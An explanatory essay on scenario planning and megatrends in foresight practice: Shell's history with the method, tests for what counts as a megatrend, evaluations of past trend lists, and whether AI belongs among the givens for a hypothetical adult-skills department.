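# Megatrends and planning horizons in scenario planning for the future of AI

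## What foresight practitioners do before they write scenarios

Scenario planning is a way to prepare decisions when future conditions are unknown. A team describes a few different futures, each plausible and internally consistent, and then asks how a plan would fare in each. Oil companies, armed forces, ministries and health agencies use the method, and researchers have more recently applied it to artificial intelligence. Most of the work comes before anyone writes a scenario. Practitioners of foresight, the broader field that includes scenario planning, first choose which decision the exercise should inform and how far ahead to look. They then list the forces changing the area they are studying and decide which to treat as given. They usually treat megatrends, which are global drivers of change that are slow to reverse, as given.

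### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one plausible future in a set. Unlike a forecast, which states what will probably happen, it isn't presented as the most likely outcome. Traditional methods produce two to eight scenarios, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice's 2019 paper *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI).

A forecast that gives three numbers instead of one is still a forecast, not a set of scenarios. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's manual for British government policy teams, explains that most forecasting models project historical trends forward. A modeller can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high, medium and low results, but all three rest on one fixed view of how the system works and can fail together if the system changes. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell,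 made the same complaint about business planners. He gave the example of a planner who writes that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995, which doesn't help anyone make a decision.

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. In his view, the world often stays much the same, so people come to rely on forecasts, which then fail when a big change comes. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US national product would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

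Forecasting and scenario writing differ slightly less than practitioners suggest, because a forecaster can also assign a probability to a break in the trend. Scenario writers usually don't assign probabilities, so they can't tell a minister which future is most likely. But they can work out in detail a future that a forecaster might give a 10% chance and pass over.

### Terms

The examples in this table all concern an imaginary water company.

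| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | A visible pattern of change over time | Water use per household has fallen for ten years |
| Driver | Any force that changes the matter under study, whether or not its direction is known | Government policy on how much river water farms may take |
| Focal question | The decision or issue that the exercise is meant to inform | Should the company build a second reservoir? |
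| Strategic challenge | A problem or opening that a driver creates for a particular organisation's aims | Hotter summers raise demand in the weeks when the rivers run low |
| Predetermined element | A development already so far under way that it appears in every scenario | Builders are finishing 20,000 homes that will need water |
| Critical uncertainty | A driver that matters greatly to the focal question and whose outcome is unknown | Whether the regulator will let prices rise enough to pay for a reservoir |
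| Weak signal | An early and ambiguous sign of a change that may or may not grow | Two local factories have begun to recycle all their water |
| Wild card | An improbable event with very large effects | A chemical spill closes the main river intake for a year |

Usage varies between manuals. GO-Science calls the focal question a "scoping question" and uses "driver" only for a trend that affects the policy area being studied, so the same trend may be a driver for the pensions ministry and background for the navy. In the table, "driver" has a wider sense that also covers forces whose direction is still disputed.

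People sometimes confuse weak signals, which an observer can already point to, with wild cards, which have not happened and probably never will. People who scan for change mostly look for weak signals, but few have checked how often those signals become important. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) reviewed 79 publications on scanning and foresight and found only one formal evaluation of a scan. In that evaluation, researchers went back after ten years to 15 issues the scan had picked out and found that five had become much more important. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of 15 issues picked by some other method would have become much more important too.

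### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning has military origins. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US air force, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Sources disagree on when the method was first used. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) dates its first use by RAND, the US military and the French government to the 1950s, while Gruetzemacher and Paradice say it began at RAND in the 1960s. Kahn left RAND in 1961, which favours the earlier date.

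Wack took the idea into business. Wilkinson and Kupers, in Harvard Business Review (2013), describe him as a former magazine editor with an interest in Eastern mysticism. He headed planning at Shell's French company before he and Edward Newland built up the practice for the whole group. His first scenarios for France combined two obvious unknowns: how much natural gas would reach the market, and whether the French state would liberalise its oil rules. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios, which led only to simplistic, conflicting strategies. A later set of four, written for Shell's top management, was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but the managers could not use it either.

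Wack concluded that the planners had combined unknowns before finding out which things were really unknown. He began to separate uncertainties from predetermined elements, which he defined as events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He used the Ganges as an example. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, anyone who knows the river can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

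To apply the distinction to oil, Wack's team studied producers one at a time, asking how much oil each country had in the ground and how much revenue its economy could usefully absorb. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than its government could sensibly spend. Indonesia had a large population and badly needed money, but its reserves were far smaller. On this analysis, no producer had both the oil and the motive to keep raising output as fast as importers' demand was growing. Supply had seemed as if it might keep up with demand, but now it looked certain not to.

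In September 1972 the team showed Shell's directors two families of scenarios. The first took a supply disruption as given. For the second, the team assumed that enough oil would somehow appear and worked out what that would require. One scenario in the second family required large discoveries in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance. If there were only three provinces and their outcomes were independent, the joint chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. By 1973 the planners had dropped this family and put the disruption into every scenario they took seriously. They left open when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would respond. They also kept two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the shock by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

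The embargo came in October 1973, and the episode made the method's reputation. The story calls for some caution because Wack was describing his own team twelve years later. He also reported that the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, and that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on them in the months that followed.

Later writers tried to make the search for predetermined elements more systematic. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* sorts them into four kinds:

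- demographic trends, since most of the people who will be of working age in fifteen years are already alive;
- economic action and reaction, as when a high price draws in new suppliers;
- the reversal of trends that cannot go on;
- scheduled events, such as an election or the expiry of a treaty.

The list is useful for prompting a group, but the group can still misread the facts. Wack thought that errors in futures studies came from poor observation more often than from poor reasoning.

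Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s and then co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network, set out an eight-step method for scenario planning in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). In Mind Tools' summary of the opening steps, a team starts from a specific decision, lists the factors on which its success depends (customers, suppliers, competitors) and then lists the larger driving forces. Next, the team ranks these by importance and uncertainty, picks the few uncertainties that will set the scenarios apart, writes the stories and works out what they imply for the decision. In the last step, which FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* adapts for workshops, participants look for signs in the present that the world is moving towards one scenario or another. Signs chosen in advance for this purpose are called signposts.

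French planners had meanwhile built their own tradition, *la prospective*. Its founder, Gaston Berger, held that people should study the future in order to shape it. From the 1970s the economist Michel Godet gave the school formal procedures. Wack relied on judgement and storytelling, but Godet's followers use matrices to record how strongly each driver influences the others, what each actor wants and can do, and which combinations of outcomes are consistent. They also ask experts for probabilities, so they can estimate how likely a scenario is.

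### The order of work

Manuals differ in their tools and labels, but most of them follow roughly this order.

1. Frame the focal question and the horizon. The team agrees on the decision, the boundaries of the system and the date up to which it will look.
2. Scan. People read outside their usual sources for trends and weak signals. GO-Science suggests that each scanner write up one item a week on a single page, so that ten scanners have about 60 items after six weeks.
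3. Identify drivers. The group works through a checklist (political, economic, social, technological, legal, environmental) and names each driver precisely. "Sustained economic growth in China" will do and "the economy" will not.
4. Map drivers to challenges. For each driver the group asks what problem or opening it creates for this organisation in particular.
5. Select uncertainties. The group places every driver on a grid, with importance to the policy area on one axis and certainty of outcome on the other. Important drivers with a certain outcome are the predetermined elements, and the organisation can act on them now. Important drivers with an uncertain outcome are the critical uncertainties, from which the group builds its scenarios. It tracks or sets aside the rest.
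6. Write the scenarios.
7. Test decisions. The team runs each option through every scenario, notes where it breaks, and chooses signposts to watch.

The fourth step is the one manuals most often merge with others. GO-Science has no separate exercise for it. A group does part of it when judging how important each driver is to the policy area, and part when listing opportunities and threats. Because the step gets so little attention, participants can easily end up ranking drivers by their importance to the world at large rather than to the policy area.

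Practitioners also disagree about when to fix the horizon. GO-Science includes the timeframe in the opening question. RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, sets it only after the group has ranked its drivers, reasoning that a sensible horizon depends partly on which drivers matter. But the people doing the scanning need some date in mind to know what is worth reporting. The obvious solution seems to be to set a provisional date and revise it after the ranking.

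### How the early steps limit the scenarios

Scenario writers can only use the material that earlier steps produce, and the wording of the question is the first limit on that material. GO-Science gives the example of a transport team that could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If the team chooses the car, it is likely to miss wider changes in how people travel.

The planning horizon also affects which changes planners notice. Shell's 1965 planning system covered six years, and Wack says its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same". The company later commissioned experimental studies of the year 2000, which first showed its planners that expansion could not continue and that the advantage in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers.

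If the scan misses a driver, that driver is absent from the grid, and no later step reveals the omission. If a team marks an uncertain driver as certain, it takes the same value in every scenario, so testing a plan against all of them cannot reveal the mistake. The plan will look robust because the scenarios share an error. This is the main reason to be careful about what counts as a megatrend, since teams tend to treat a driver with that label as certain and leave it untested.

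In the common version of Schwartz's method, the group then narrows its remaining drivers to two critical uncertainties. FoAM warns that the resulting scenarios tend to be caricatures of the present more than radically imagined futures.

Organisations with a proud past find it especially hard to separate predetermined elements from uncertainties. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, the home of American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three futures. In one, the center became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. The leaders rejected all three at a retreat in 2006. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, though SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. They wrote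 their own alternatives, organised around destinations in space, and took the center's dominance for granted. In effect, they treated their own position as a predetermined element. The center came to accept the integrator idea in the years after the retreat. This is a single case, and an insider of three decades led the study.

The best protection is probably to go through the steps more than once. Wack found it almost impossible to reach useful scenarios directly. His team first wrote an exploratory set to learn how the system worked, then used it to correct their view of what was fixed before writing the set meant for decisions.

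### The adult-skills department

Suppose that a government department for adult skills must decide in 2026 whether to rebuild its retraining system. At present it pays colleges to teach fixed courses to adults who have lost their jobs or expect to. A rebuild would take years and absorb much of the budget. The department's focal question is this:

*Should we begin in 2026 to rebuild the retraining system for adults, or keep the present system and adapt it piece by piece?*

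The question covers publicly funded training for people who have left initial education, but not schools or universities. The department has not yet set a horizon. Its ministers are thinking mostly about AI, but the question does not mention it. Asking how to retrain adults for an AI economy would mean choosing the most important driver before anyone had scanned for others.

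## What counts as a megatrend and how one is identified

The adult-skills department has a question but no list of trends it can take as given. When its staff start one, they will propose the ageing of the workforce, globalisation and remote work, all of which people call megatrends. Before the department treats any of these as certain, it needs tests that can rule out trends that don't qualify.

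### Definitions

The American futurist John Naisbitt popularised the word "megatrend" with his 1982 book *Megatrends*. Kuhn and Margellos (2023), in *The Role of Think Tanks in Megatrends Analysis and Future Research*, put its sales at more than 14 million copies. Naisbitt meant large social, economic, political and technological changes that influence people for "between seven and ten years, or longer". Göll, in *Trends und Megatrends als Ansatz der modernen Zukunftsforschung*, takes this definition from a 1990 sequel and notes that the first book has a similar one. The definition sets a low threshold, and Naisbitt wrote mainly about the United States.

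Later definitions are stricter. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tracks 14 megatrends. The Commission's *What is the Megatrends Hub* defines them as global driving forces that people can already observe and that will probably continue to have a significant influence "for a few decades".

Eric Palomaa of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes trends from megatrends in CSIS's *Agency in an Age of Uncertainty*. He describes a trend as a near- to mid-term shift that people often observe in isolation, such as his daughter's obsession with the soundtrack of *KPop Demon Hunters*. He describes a megatrend as "a long-term, sustained force reshaping the global landscape", but doesn't say how many years count as long-term.

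Kuhn and Margellos ask for a perspective of ten to fifteen years or more, and for a strong influence on several spheres of life in many countries. They complain that writers on megatrends seldom use a set of criteria, and they offer five:

- how much researchers study the trend;
- how much attention politicians pay to it;
- how far it interests global investors and businesses;
- how widely the media cover it;
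- how much attention social movements pay to it.

All five criteria measure attention, so a fashionable trend can score well. A slow loss of farm soil could change a billion lives and still score badly if few people noticed it. Kuhn and Margellos use the criteria to rank big trends, and they work tolerably well for that because the attention of powerful people is part of what gives a trend its effects. But we can't tell from attention whether a trend will last. Their list of twelve megatrends includes both demographic change and sustainable finance, although sustainable finance depends heavily on what investors want and on rules that a new government could repeal.

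Göll, drawing on the work of a German futures institute, lists six features of a megatrend. It lasts at least 15 years before it peaks (some say 30), affects most areas of life, is global even if it advances at different speeds, survives temporary setbacks, has a direction, and strengthens or weakens other megatrends.

| Source | Reach | Breadth | Duration | Resistance to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
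| Naisbitt | Mainly the United States | Social, economic, political, technological | Seven to ten years or longer | No condition |
| European Commission | Global | No condition | Visible now, influential for a few decades | Likely to continue |
| CSIS | Global | No condition | Long-term, with no number | Mostly immune to market swings and the news cycle |
| Kuhn and Margellos | Many countries | Political, economic, environmental, social, cultural | Ten to fifteen years and beyond | No condition |
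| Göll | Global, at different speeds | All or many areas of life | At least 15 years before the peak | Survives temporary setbacks |

### The four tests

These definitions overlap enough to give four questions to ask of any candidate.

- Reach: does the change appear in most regions of the world?
- Breadth: does it alter several areas of life, such as work, family, politics and health?
- Duration: will it go on for a decade or more?
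- Resistance to reversal: if governments, firms or households wanted to undo it, would they need many years to do so?

A trend can last long enough to count as a megatrend but not be widespread enough. Urbanisation, for example, began in Mesopotamia more than five thousand years ago, but for most of the time since then it happened in relatively few regions. Göll thinks it has been a megatrend only for the last two or three decades, during which it has spread across the world with much greater force.

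Resistance to reversal matters most to a scenario team because it's the only one of the four that justifies giving a driver the same value in every scenario. Most definitions are vague about it. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *CIFS Toolkit for Applied Strategic Foresight* describes megatrends as forces that mostly keep their direction even in turbulent times, and as the closest thing to "relative certainty" about the future. That describes how megatrends have behaved but gives no reason to expect them to continue that way.

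It's more useful to ask what keeps the trend going. Some trends depend on things that take decades to change, such as a population's age structure, a city's buildings or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Trends that depend on a law, a price or a habit can reverse within a year or two, however long they have lasted.

### Ways of finding megatrends

Naisbitt looked for megatrends in newspapers, using a form of content analysis, the systematic study of what people publish. During the Second World War, American intelligence officers had judged conditions inside Germany and estimated casualties from the factory openings, train arrivals and obituaries in German newspapers. In *Megatrends*, a paper about the methods of Naisbitt's consultancy, Block explains how its analysts adapted the idea.

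Each week the group monitored several hundred local American newspapers, as well as trade journals and government papers. They relied on the "news hole", the space a newspaper gives to news. For economic reasons this space hardly changes over time, so editors have to drop something when they add a new subject. According to the group, stories about the environment took space from stories about civil rights in the early 1970s and overtook them in 1973.

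Counting newspaper articles wasn't enough to identify a trend. Education held steady at about 14% of articles for a decade, while those articles turned to privatisation, teacher competence and falling achievement. So the analysts also looked for events that changed how people behaved. In 1983, for example, the US government restricted what it paid hospitals for treating the elderly. Hospital administrators responded by refusing to take Medicare assignments, and many old people went without care. If a similar event produced a similar response in an unrelated area, the analysts took this as further evidence of a trend. They then checked the trend against data that other researchers had collected for other purposes.

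This method misses changes that don't make news. Newspapers don't report each month's small rise in the median age, for example. The news hole also reflects what editors choose to print, so a fall in coverage of civil rights is weak evidence that civil rights had come to matter less. The reasoning behind the news hole also doesn't apply to the web, where a publisher can add a story without dropping another.

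Block wrote that the group had proved its method "time and time again", but she gave examples of success without saying how often the method had failed. Her own forecast for the aviation industry was partly right. She expected companies to need fewer travel agents because satellite ticket printers would become as common in offices as fax machines. Companies did need fewer, but mainly because people booked online and airlines stopped issuing paper tickets.

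Naisbitt's analysts also wanted to catch trends before the public noticed them, which is odd because megatrends are so large. TAB (2014), the office that advises the German parliament on technology, describes megatrends as obviously dominant developments and leaves the search for faint early signs to horizon scanning. On that view, megatrends are easy to find, and the difficult part is deciding how to group them and which will last.

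Institutes that publish lists of megatrends today mostly scan for trends, cluster them and then ask experts to review the result. Megatrends come mostly from what the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies calls environmental scanning, which gathers data on forces that are already visible. An analyst at an adult-skills department might collect news of rising pension ages, job adverts aimed at retired engineers, and figures on students over 50. She could group these as "longer working lives", then combine that group with falling school rolls and rising demand for care into a cluster called ageing. The institute likewise describes megatrends as bundles of trends that point in the same general direction but are not wholly parallel.

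At the Joint Research Centre, for example, experts from different research teams review each megatrend by compiling numbers and other evidence, which they keep broadly up to date. They also record the range of views among interested groups about where the trend is going.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has published two lists of megatrends, ten years apart. CSIRO's *Megatrends-2022* describes megatrends as trajectories of change that form where many trends meet and that build gradually before they show their full force. The second report, *Our Future World* (Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2022), looks ahead over the coming decades. According to CSIRO's *Our Future World* page, the team used an approach similar to that of the first report and traced how the earlier megatrends had developed since. Few publishers of such lists revisit their earlier work this way.

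The clustering step depends heavily on judgement. CSIRO's *Seven megatrends that will shape the next 20 years* (2022) covers much of the same ground as the five megatrends at CSIS, the twelve of Kuhn and Margellos, and the fourteen in the European Commission's *The Megatrends Hub*, which has no separate entry for AI. The number of megatrends depends on where analysts draw the boundaries. A broad cluster can also hide opposing changes, so "connectivity" may look steady if online meetings multiply while cross-border factory investment falls. When all the reviewers work for one institution, they may share the assumptions that produced the clusters.

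A Delphi survey deals with part of that problem by keeping experts apart. The organiser picks a panel and sends every member the same statements, for example that workers over 55 will make up a larger share of the workforce in 2040 than today. Each panellist rates the statements alone and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the panellists revise their ratings. The rounds stop when the answers change little from one to the next. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others.

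But the panel can only rate the statements it is given. If the organiser leaves out pandemics and never invites additions, the panel won't warn of one. Feedback may also pull answers towards the middle. That is a drawback when the question is whether a trend will reverse, because the lone panellist who expects a reversal may know something the others don't.

Text mining does what Naisbitt did with newspapers, but with far more material than a room of analysts could read. A researcher collects documents such as patents, research abstracts or news reports. Software groups words that tend to occur together into topics and plots each topic's share of the collection by year. The researcher then names the topics. A change in vocabulary can still look like a change in the world. For example, telecommuting may seem to die out when people have just started calling it "remote work". A topic can also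 grow because funders like the word. If the researcher sets the topics too broadly, the software will reproduce Block's education problem and show a flat 14%.

Newspapers, scans and text mining provide evidence of what has happened so far, while Delphi panels provide opinions about the future. None of these methods can establish whether a trend would be hard to reverse. That requires a separate argument about causes, as the department's three candidates show.

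### Three hard cases

Population ageing best meets the criteria for a megatrend. CSIS traces it to falling fertility and rising life expectancy, which have raised the median age of societies around the world since the 1960s. It affects pensions, housing, health care, voting and the supply of workers. It would also be very slow to reverse. If birth rates doubled next year, the extra children would not reach the department's courses until the mid-2040s.

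Even so, the department should be careful about how far ahead it applies the claim. CSIS expects the working-age population of the 38 OECD countries, most of them rich, to shrink by 20% by the end of the century, and China's to shrink by nearly 70%. Most of the people who will be of working age then have not been born yet, so the figures depend on how many children people will have decades from now. Ageing over the next twenty years is about as close to certain as social change gets, but a reasonable person could doubt a projection for the next seventy-five.

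The reach of ageing is also uneven. Rich countries and China face shrinking workforces, but working-age populations in much of Africa will grow, and CSIS expects the continent to have 24% of the world's workforce by 2050. A country can also change its age structure through migration, which the world as a whole can't do. This may be why the Joint Research Centre calls its entry "increasing demographic imbalances" rather than "ageing".

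In 2007 few people would have objected to calling globalisation a megatrend. It had gone on for decades, reached most of the world, and affected many parts of life, from wages to food. Göll still lists "intensified globalisation" among the commonly cited examples, but its direction has been much harder to state since the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS reports that governments have notified the World Trade Organization of 620 regional trade agreements, 145% more than in 2008. Palomaa reads this as fragmentation, because countries are replacing a worldwide system with smaller deals among allies. But each agreement also makes trade easier between its members, so another analyst could cite the same number as evidence that integration has continued.

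Globalisation therefore meets the criteria of reach, breadth and past duration, but not resistance to reversal, because tariffs, sanctions and export bans can undo parts of it within months. The department can sensibly split it into an assumption and a critical uncertainty. The assumption is that employers in its country will continue to depend to some degree on foreign customers and suppliers. The uncertainty is whether that dependence will grow or shrink over fifteen years, which matters to anyone deciding whether to train people for export industries.

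Remote work grew slowly until 2020, when lockdowns sent office workers home all over the world. It had broad effects, including on city centres, commuter railways, house prices and childcare. But it is available mainly to people who work at a desk, which rules out most nurses, builders and farm workers. As of 2026, the surge is six years old, which is too recent to meet the duration criterion. It also fails the resistance criterion, because employers can reverse much of it by ordering staff back to the office, as many have done.

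Remote work still matters to the department, which has to decide how much of its teaching to put online. A driver can matter a great deal to one organisation without being a megatrend. Remote work fits better as one trend within a larger cluster, such as the Commission's "changing nature of work", and the department can put the future level of remote work on the grid as an uncertainty.

### How past lists have fared

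Naisbitt's ten trends all took the form of a move from one thing to another. In Göll's list they run from:

- industrial society to information society;
- lower technology to higher technology;
- national economies to a world economy;
- short term to long term;
- centralisation to decentralisation;
- institutional help to self-help;
- representative democracy to participatory democracy;
- hierarchies to networks;
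- north to south;
- "either/or" to multiple options.

Kuhn and Margellos credit Naisbitt with accurately predicting the information society. His prediction of a world economy also looks right, at least until 2008, as does his predicted shift from north to south, by which he meant Americans moving to the southern and western states. The move to long-term thinking he predicted is hard to find. The evidence on decentralisation is mixed, since the internet let anyone publish but a handful of companies came to own the places where people publish. It's difficult to imagine evidence that would count against his prediction of multiple options.

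Naisbitt's forecasts are hard to score because he gave directions without amounts or dates. A generous reader could give him eight out of ten and a harsh one three. The trends he most clearly got right were also well under way when he wrote. He might not have seen that as a flaw, since he wrote in 1982 that the most reliable way to anticipate the future was to understand the present.

Since 1997, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American government, has published *Global Trends* reports that look 15 to 20 years ahead. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reviewed the series in "Trending Upward", a 2012 article for *Foreign Policy*. They pointed out that most experts do only slightly better than dart-throwing chimps when they predict events five years ahead, and they did not expect prediction to be easier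 over 15 or 20 years. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes the passage about experts.

The council predicted in 1997 that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. This came true because the United States invaded in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The council's next report, published in January 2001, missed those attacks despite identifying the trend in terrorism. According to The Washington Times (2012), it noted that terrorist groups would go on attacking American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but mentioned neither al Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. Horowitz told the newspaper that people inside and outside the intelligence services had seen the growing threat from non-state groups in the 1990s, but had lacked the imagination to see where it might lead.

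Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012) reports that Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures. Nobody can score a statement that terrorists "will continue to find ways" to attack. If analysts make ten claims and give each a 70% chance, readers can later check whether about seven came true. Horowitz and Tetlock argued that even a small gain in accuracy could do a lot for national security. Giddy Minds' *analyzing the future* (2012) notes that they also saw value in the exercise itself, even if it improved knowledge of the future only slightly.

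There is still little evidence on such lists. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) quotes James Wirtz and Roger George, who assessed a later report in the series. They found that scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time examining why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail.

CSIRO's record follows a similar pattern. Australian Geographic's *These megatrends will shape Australia’s future* compares CSIRO's 2012 list of megatrends with events up to 2022. As expected, biodiversity kept falling, people relied more on virtual communication, rich countries aged, and the centre of the world economy moved from west to east. Few people in 2012 could have predicted the pandemic, the rise in geopolitical tension or the growing division between countries.

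In each of these cases, the forecasts were good on trends already under way and poor on reversals and shocks. That's a modest achievement, because someone who assumed that every large trend of 2012 would continue would have had the same successes. A fair test would measure whether the experts can tell which trends will continue, but nobody seems to have run one on these lists.

### Shallow lists and vague words

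Richard Slaughter, a futures scholar, made a more basic complaint in *Looking for the real 'megatrends'* (1993), arguing that lists like Naisbitt's record what is happening but leave out the beliefs and interests behind it. According to *Megatrends*, a chapter of a master's thesis on how societies imagine the future, Slaughter also found an ideological undertone in Naisbitt's books that promoted the benefits of the free market. *Beyond the Mundane* (Slaughter, 2004) describes the alternative as critical futures study, which tries to "probe beneath the surface" of social life and bring out commitments that people hold without noticing, such as the belief that growth is good.

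The Commission's current list gives him some support. It includes "growing consumption," with a forecast that the consumer class will reach almost 5 billion people by 2030, along with "aggravating resource scarcity" and "climate change and environmental degradation." Growing consumption partly causes the other two, and governments could try to change it, so a reader might reasonably ask why planners should treat it as a given. A planner who takes all three as given has accepted a political position. Commercial publishers have an extra reason to avoid such questions, since they sell to companies looking for new markets. Kuhn and Margellos observe that megatrend work tends to dwell more on opportunities than on problems, especially when consulting firms do it.

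A practical reply to Slaughter is that the department has to decide about retraining this year, and its country's workforce will age whatever anyone believes about growth. Deep beliefs are also hard to measure, and two critics may find different ones behind the same trend. Some practitioners have tried to address part of Slaughter's criticism. Göll insists that megatrends contain contradictions and provoke countertrends, and he recommends studying how they affect one another. This answers the charge of shallowness better than the charge of bias. Ageing would hold up under Slaughter's questioning, but a team should apply the same questioning to trends that depend on policy before treating them as given.

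In *Perceiving megatrends as empty signifiers* (2013), Victoria von Groddeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz apply the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of the empty signifier to megatrends. An empty signifier is a word that has lost so much of its specific content that people with different aims can all support it. "Justice" often works this way in politics, and "digitalisation" can do the same in a company. The IT, personnel and sales departments may all support a digital strategy because IT expects new servers, personnel expects training, and sales expects an online shop.

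Von Groddeck and Schwarz saw this vagueness as useful. A vague word lets an organisation whose departments want different things agree on a direction and act before it has settled the details, whereas a precise forecast would give each department something to reject. If Von Groddeck and Schwarz are right, the looseness that Kuhn and Margellos complain about is part of why the term has survived for more than forty years.

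This is probably a good description of how many organisations use megatrends, but a scenario team soon needs more precise terms, because its members can't hold a driver constant if each of them understands it differently. Vague terms are easy to find in published lists. Göll's criteria require a megatrend to have a direction, but the Commission's "changing nature of work", "changing security paradigm" and "shifting health challenges" don't specify one. Kuhn and Margellos contrast the "fluid and anarchical" world of megatrends with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for which governments agreed 169 targets and 232 indicators.

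The department doesn't need 232 indicators. It can use a vague label in the first meeting, when the aim is to bring the colleges, the finance ministry and the employers together. But before it adds anything to the list of givens, it should replace the label with a claim that someone, such as the employers, could dispute. For example, "changing nature of work" might become "between 2026 and 2040, the share of the workforce aged over 55 will rise".

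## Whether AI is a megatrend, a driver of other trends or an uncertainty

The adult-skills department's ministers will want AI on the list of givens, but published exercises differ on how to classify it. Most general reviews put AI inside a broader technology megatrend, though Finland's latest review gives it its own heading. Teams that write scenarios about AI itself usually treat its progress as a critical uncertainty.

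### How published exercises classify AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre covers AI under the megatrend *Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity* rather than in a separate entry. The megatrend's entry, last updated in November 2025, lists AI alongside biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. An earlier Commission card for the same megatrend also mentioned the metaverse, which the current text omits. A heading this broad can stay true for decades because its editors can replace the technologies listed under it, but for the same reason a planner learns little from it about any one of them.

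American intelligence analysts made a similar choice in the 2040 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, published in March 2021. It has four "structural forces": demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The council chose them partly because it could project them with reasonable confidence, so they serve much the same purpose as predetermined elements. AI is one of several technologies within the technology force. But the technology chapter, *Structural Forces* (published by ODNI, the office that oversees the council), acknowledges that timelines are uncertain. The analysts were confident that technology would transform the world by 2040, but much less sure which technology would do it, or when.

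Global Trends 2040 came out twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group that produced the Global Trends reports. According to a fact sheet from her office, her team had reviewed a draft of the next edition and concluded that it promoted a political agenda.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which looks ahead to 2055, treats AI as both a trend and a source of uncertainty. It places AI within "technological advances and connectivity", one of six global drivers, and lists the growing dependence of societies and economies on AI as one of 22 trends. It also includes the pace of technological research among its "big questions". The ministry plots all 22 trends on a chart of impact against uncertainty, as it did with "Harnessing artificial intelligence" in the previous edition, *The Future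 Starts Today*. The inclusion of AI dependence in the list of trends therefore doesn't mean that the ministry considers it certain.

AI is most prominent in *Megatrends 2026* (2026), the review by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund. The review has four themes, and its headline for technology and the economy is that AI is transforming the foundations of society. According to its page on previous reviews, Sitra wrote of rapid technological development in 2016, of technology becoming embedded in everything in 2020 and of competition over digital power in 2023. Sitra defines megatrends as slow to evolve, but its *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society* describes rapid development and equally fast adoption. It also says that the essential question is how people learn to use AI and how it will shape society. That question is still open, so a scenario team would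 treat it as an uncertainty.

Exercises about AI itself mostly treat its progress as uncertain from the start. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI advancement with talent development to produce four futures for 2030. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control the most advanced development. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses pace alone to distinguish four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assigns them no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes capability and adoption among its critical uncertainties.

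These teams still take some things about AI as given. The Government Office for Science assumes the direction of change and treats only the amount as uncertain. It scores its uncertainties from 1 to 5, but even a 1 for capability means that AI systems in 2030 are substantially more capable than today's, and a 1 for adoption means that people use them widely.

Hobbs and colleagues assume less. In their lowest scenario, people keep finding new uses for AI, but its capabilities in 2030 are about the same as in October 2025, when the team stopped gathering evidence. That plateau already looks out of date. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows the best score on the group's capability index rising by 14 points a year. Progress could still stall at a higher level, though. Both teams treat continued adoption as given, but they disagree about whether planners can count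 on more capable systems.

A list of megatrends can also include AI mainly as a driver of other trends. The UK Ministry of Defence expects technological change to increase inequality, transform economies and intensify competition between states. The Commission has separate entries for the changing nature of work and widening inequalities, and AI may affect both. If the department lists AI, changing work and rising inequality as three separate givens, it may be counting the same force three times. A scenario in which AI progress stalls would then require changes to all three.

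### The argument for calling AI a megatrend

The case for including AI among the givens uses the four tests for a megatrend:

1. AI appears in most regions of the world.
2. It changes several areas of life.
3. It will go on for a decade or more.
4. Governments, firms or households would need many years to undo it.
5. Therefore AI is a megatrend.

The conclusion follows only if "AI" means the same thing throughout, and it often doesn't. In the first two premises, it usually means the use of AI systems. People often defend the third with charts of rising capability or computing power, but use could continue for decades after capability stops rising.

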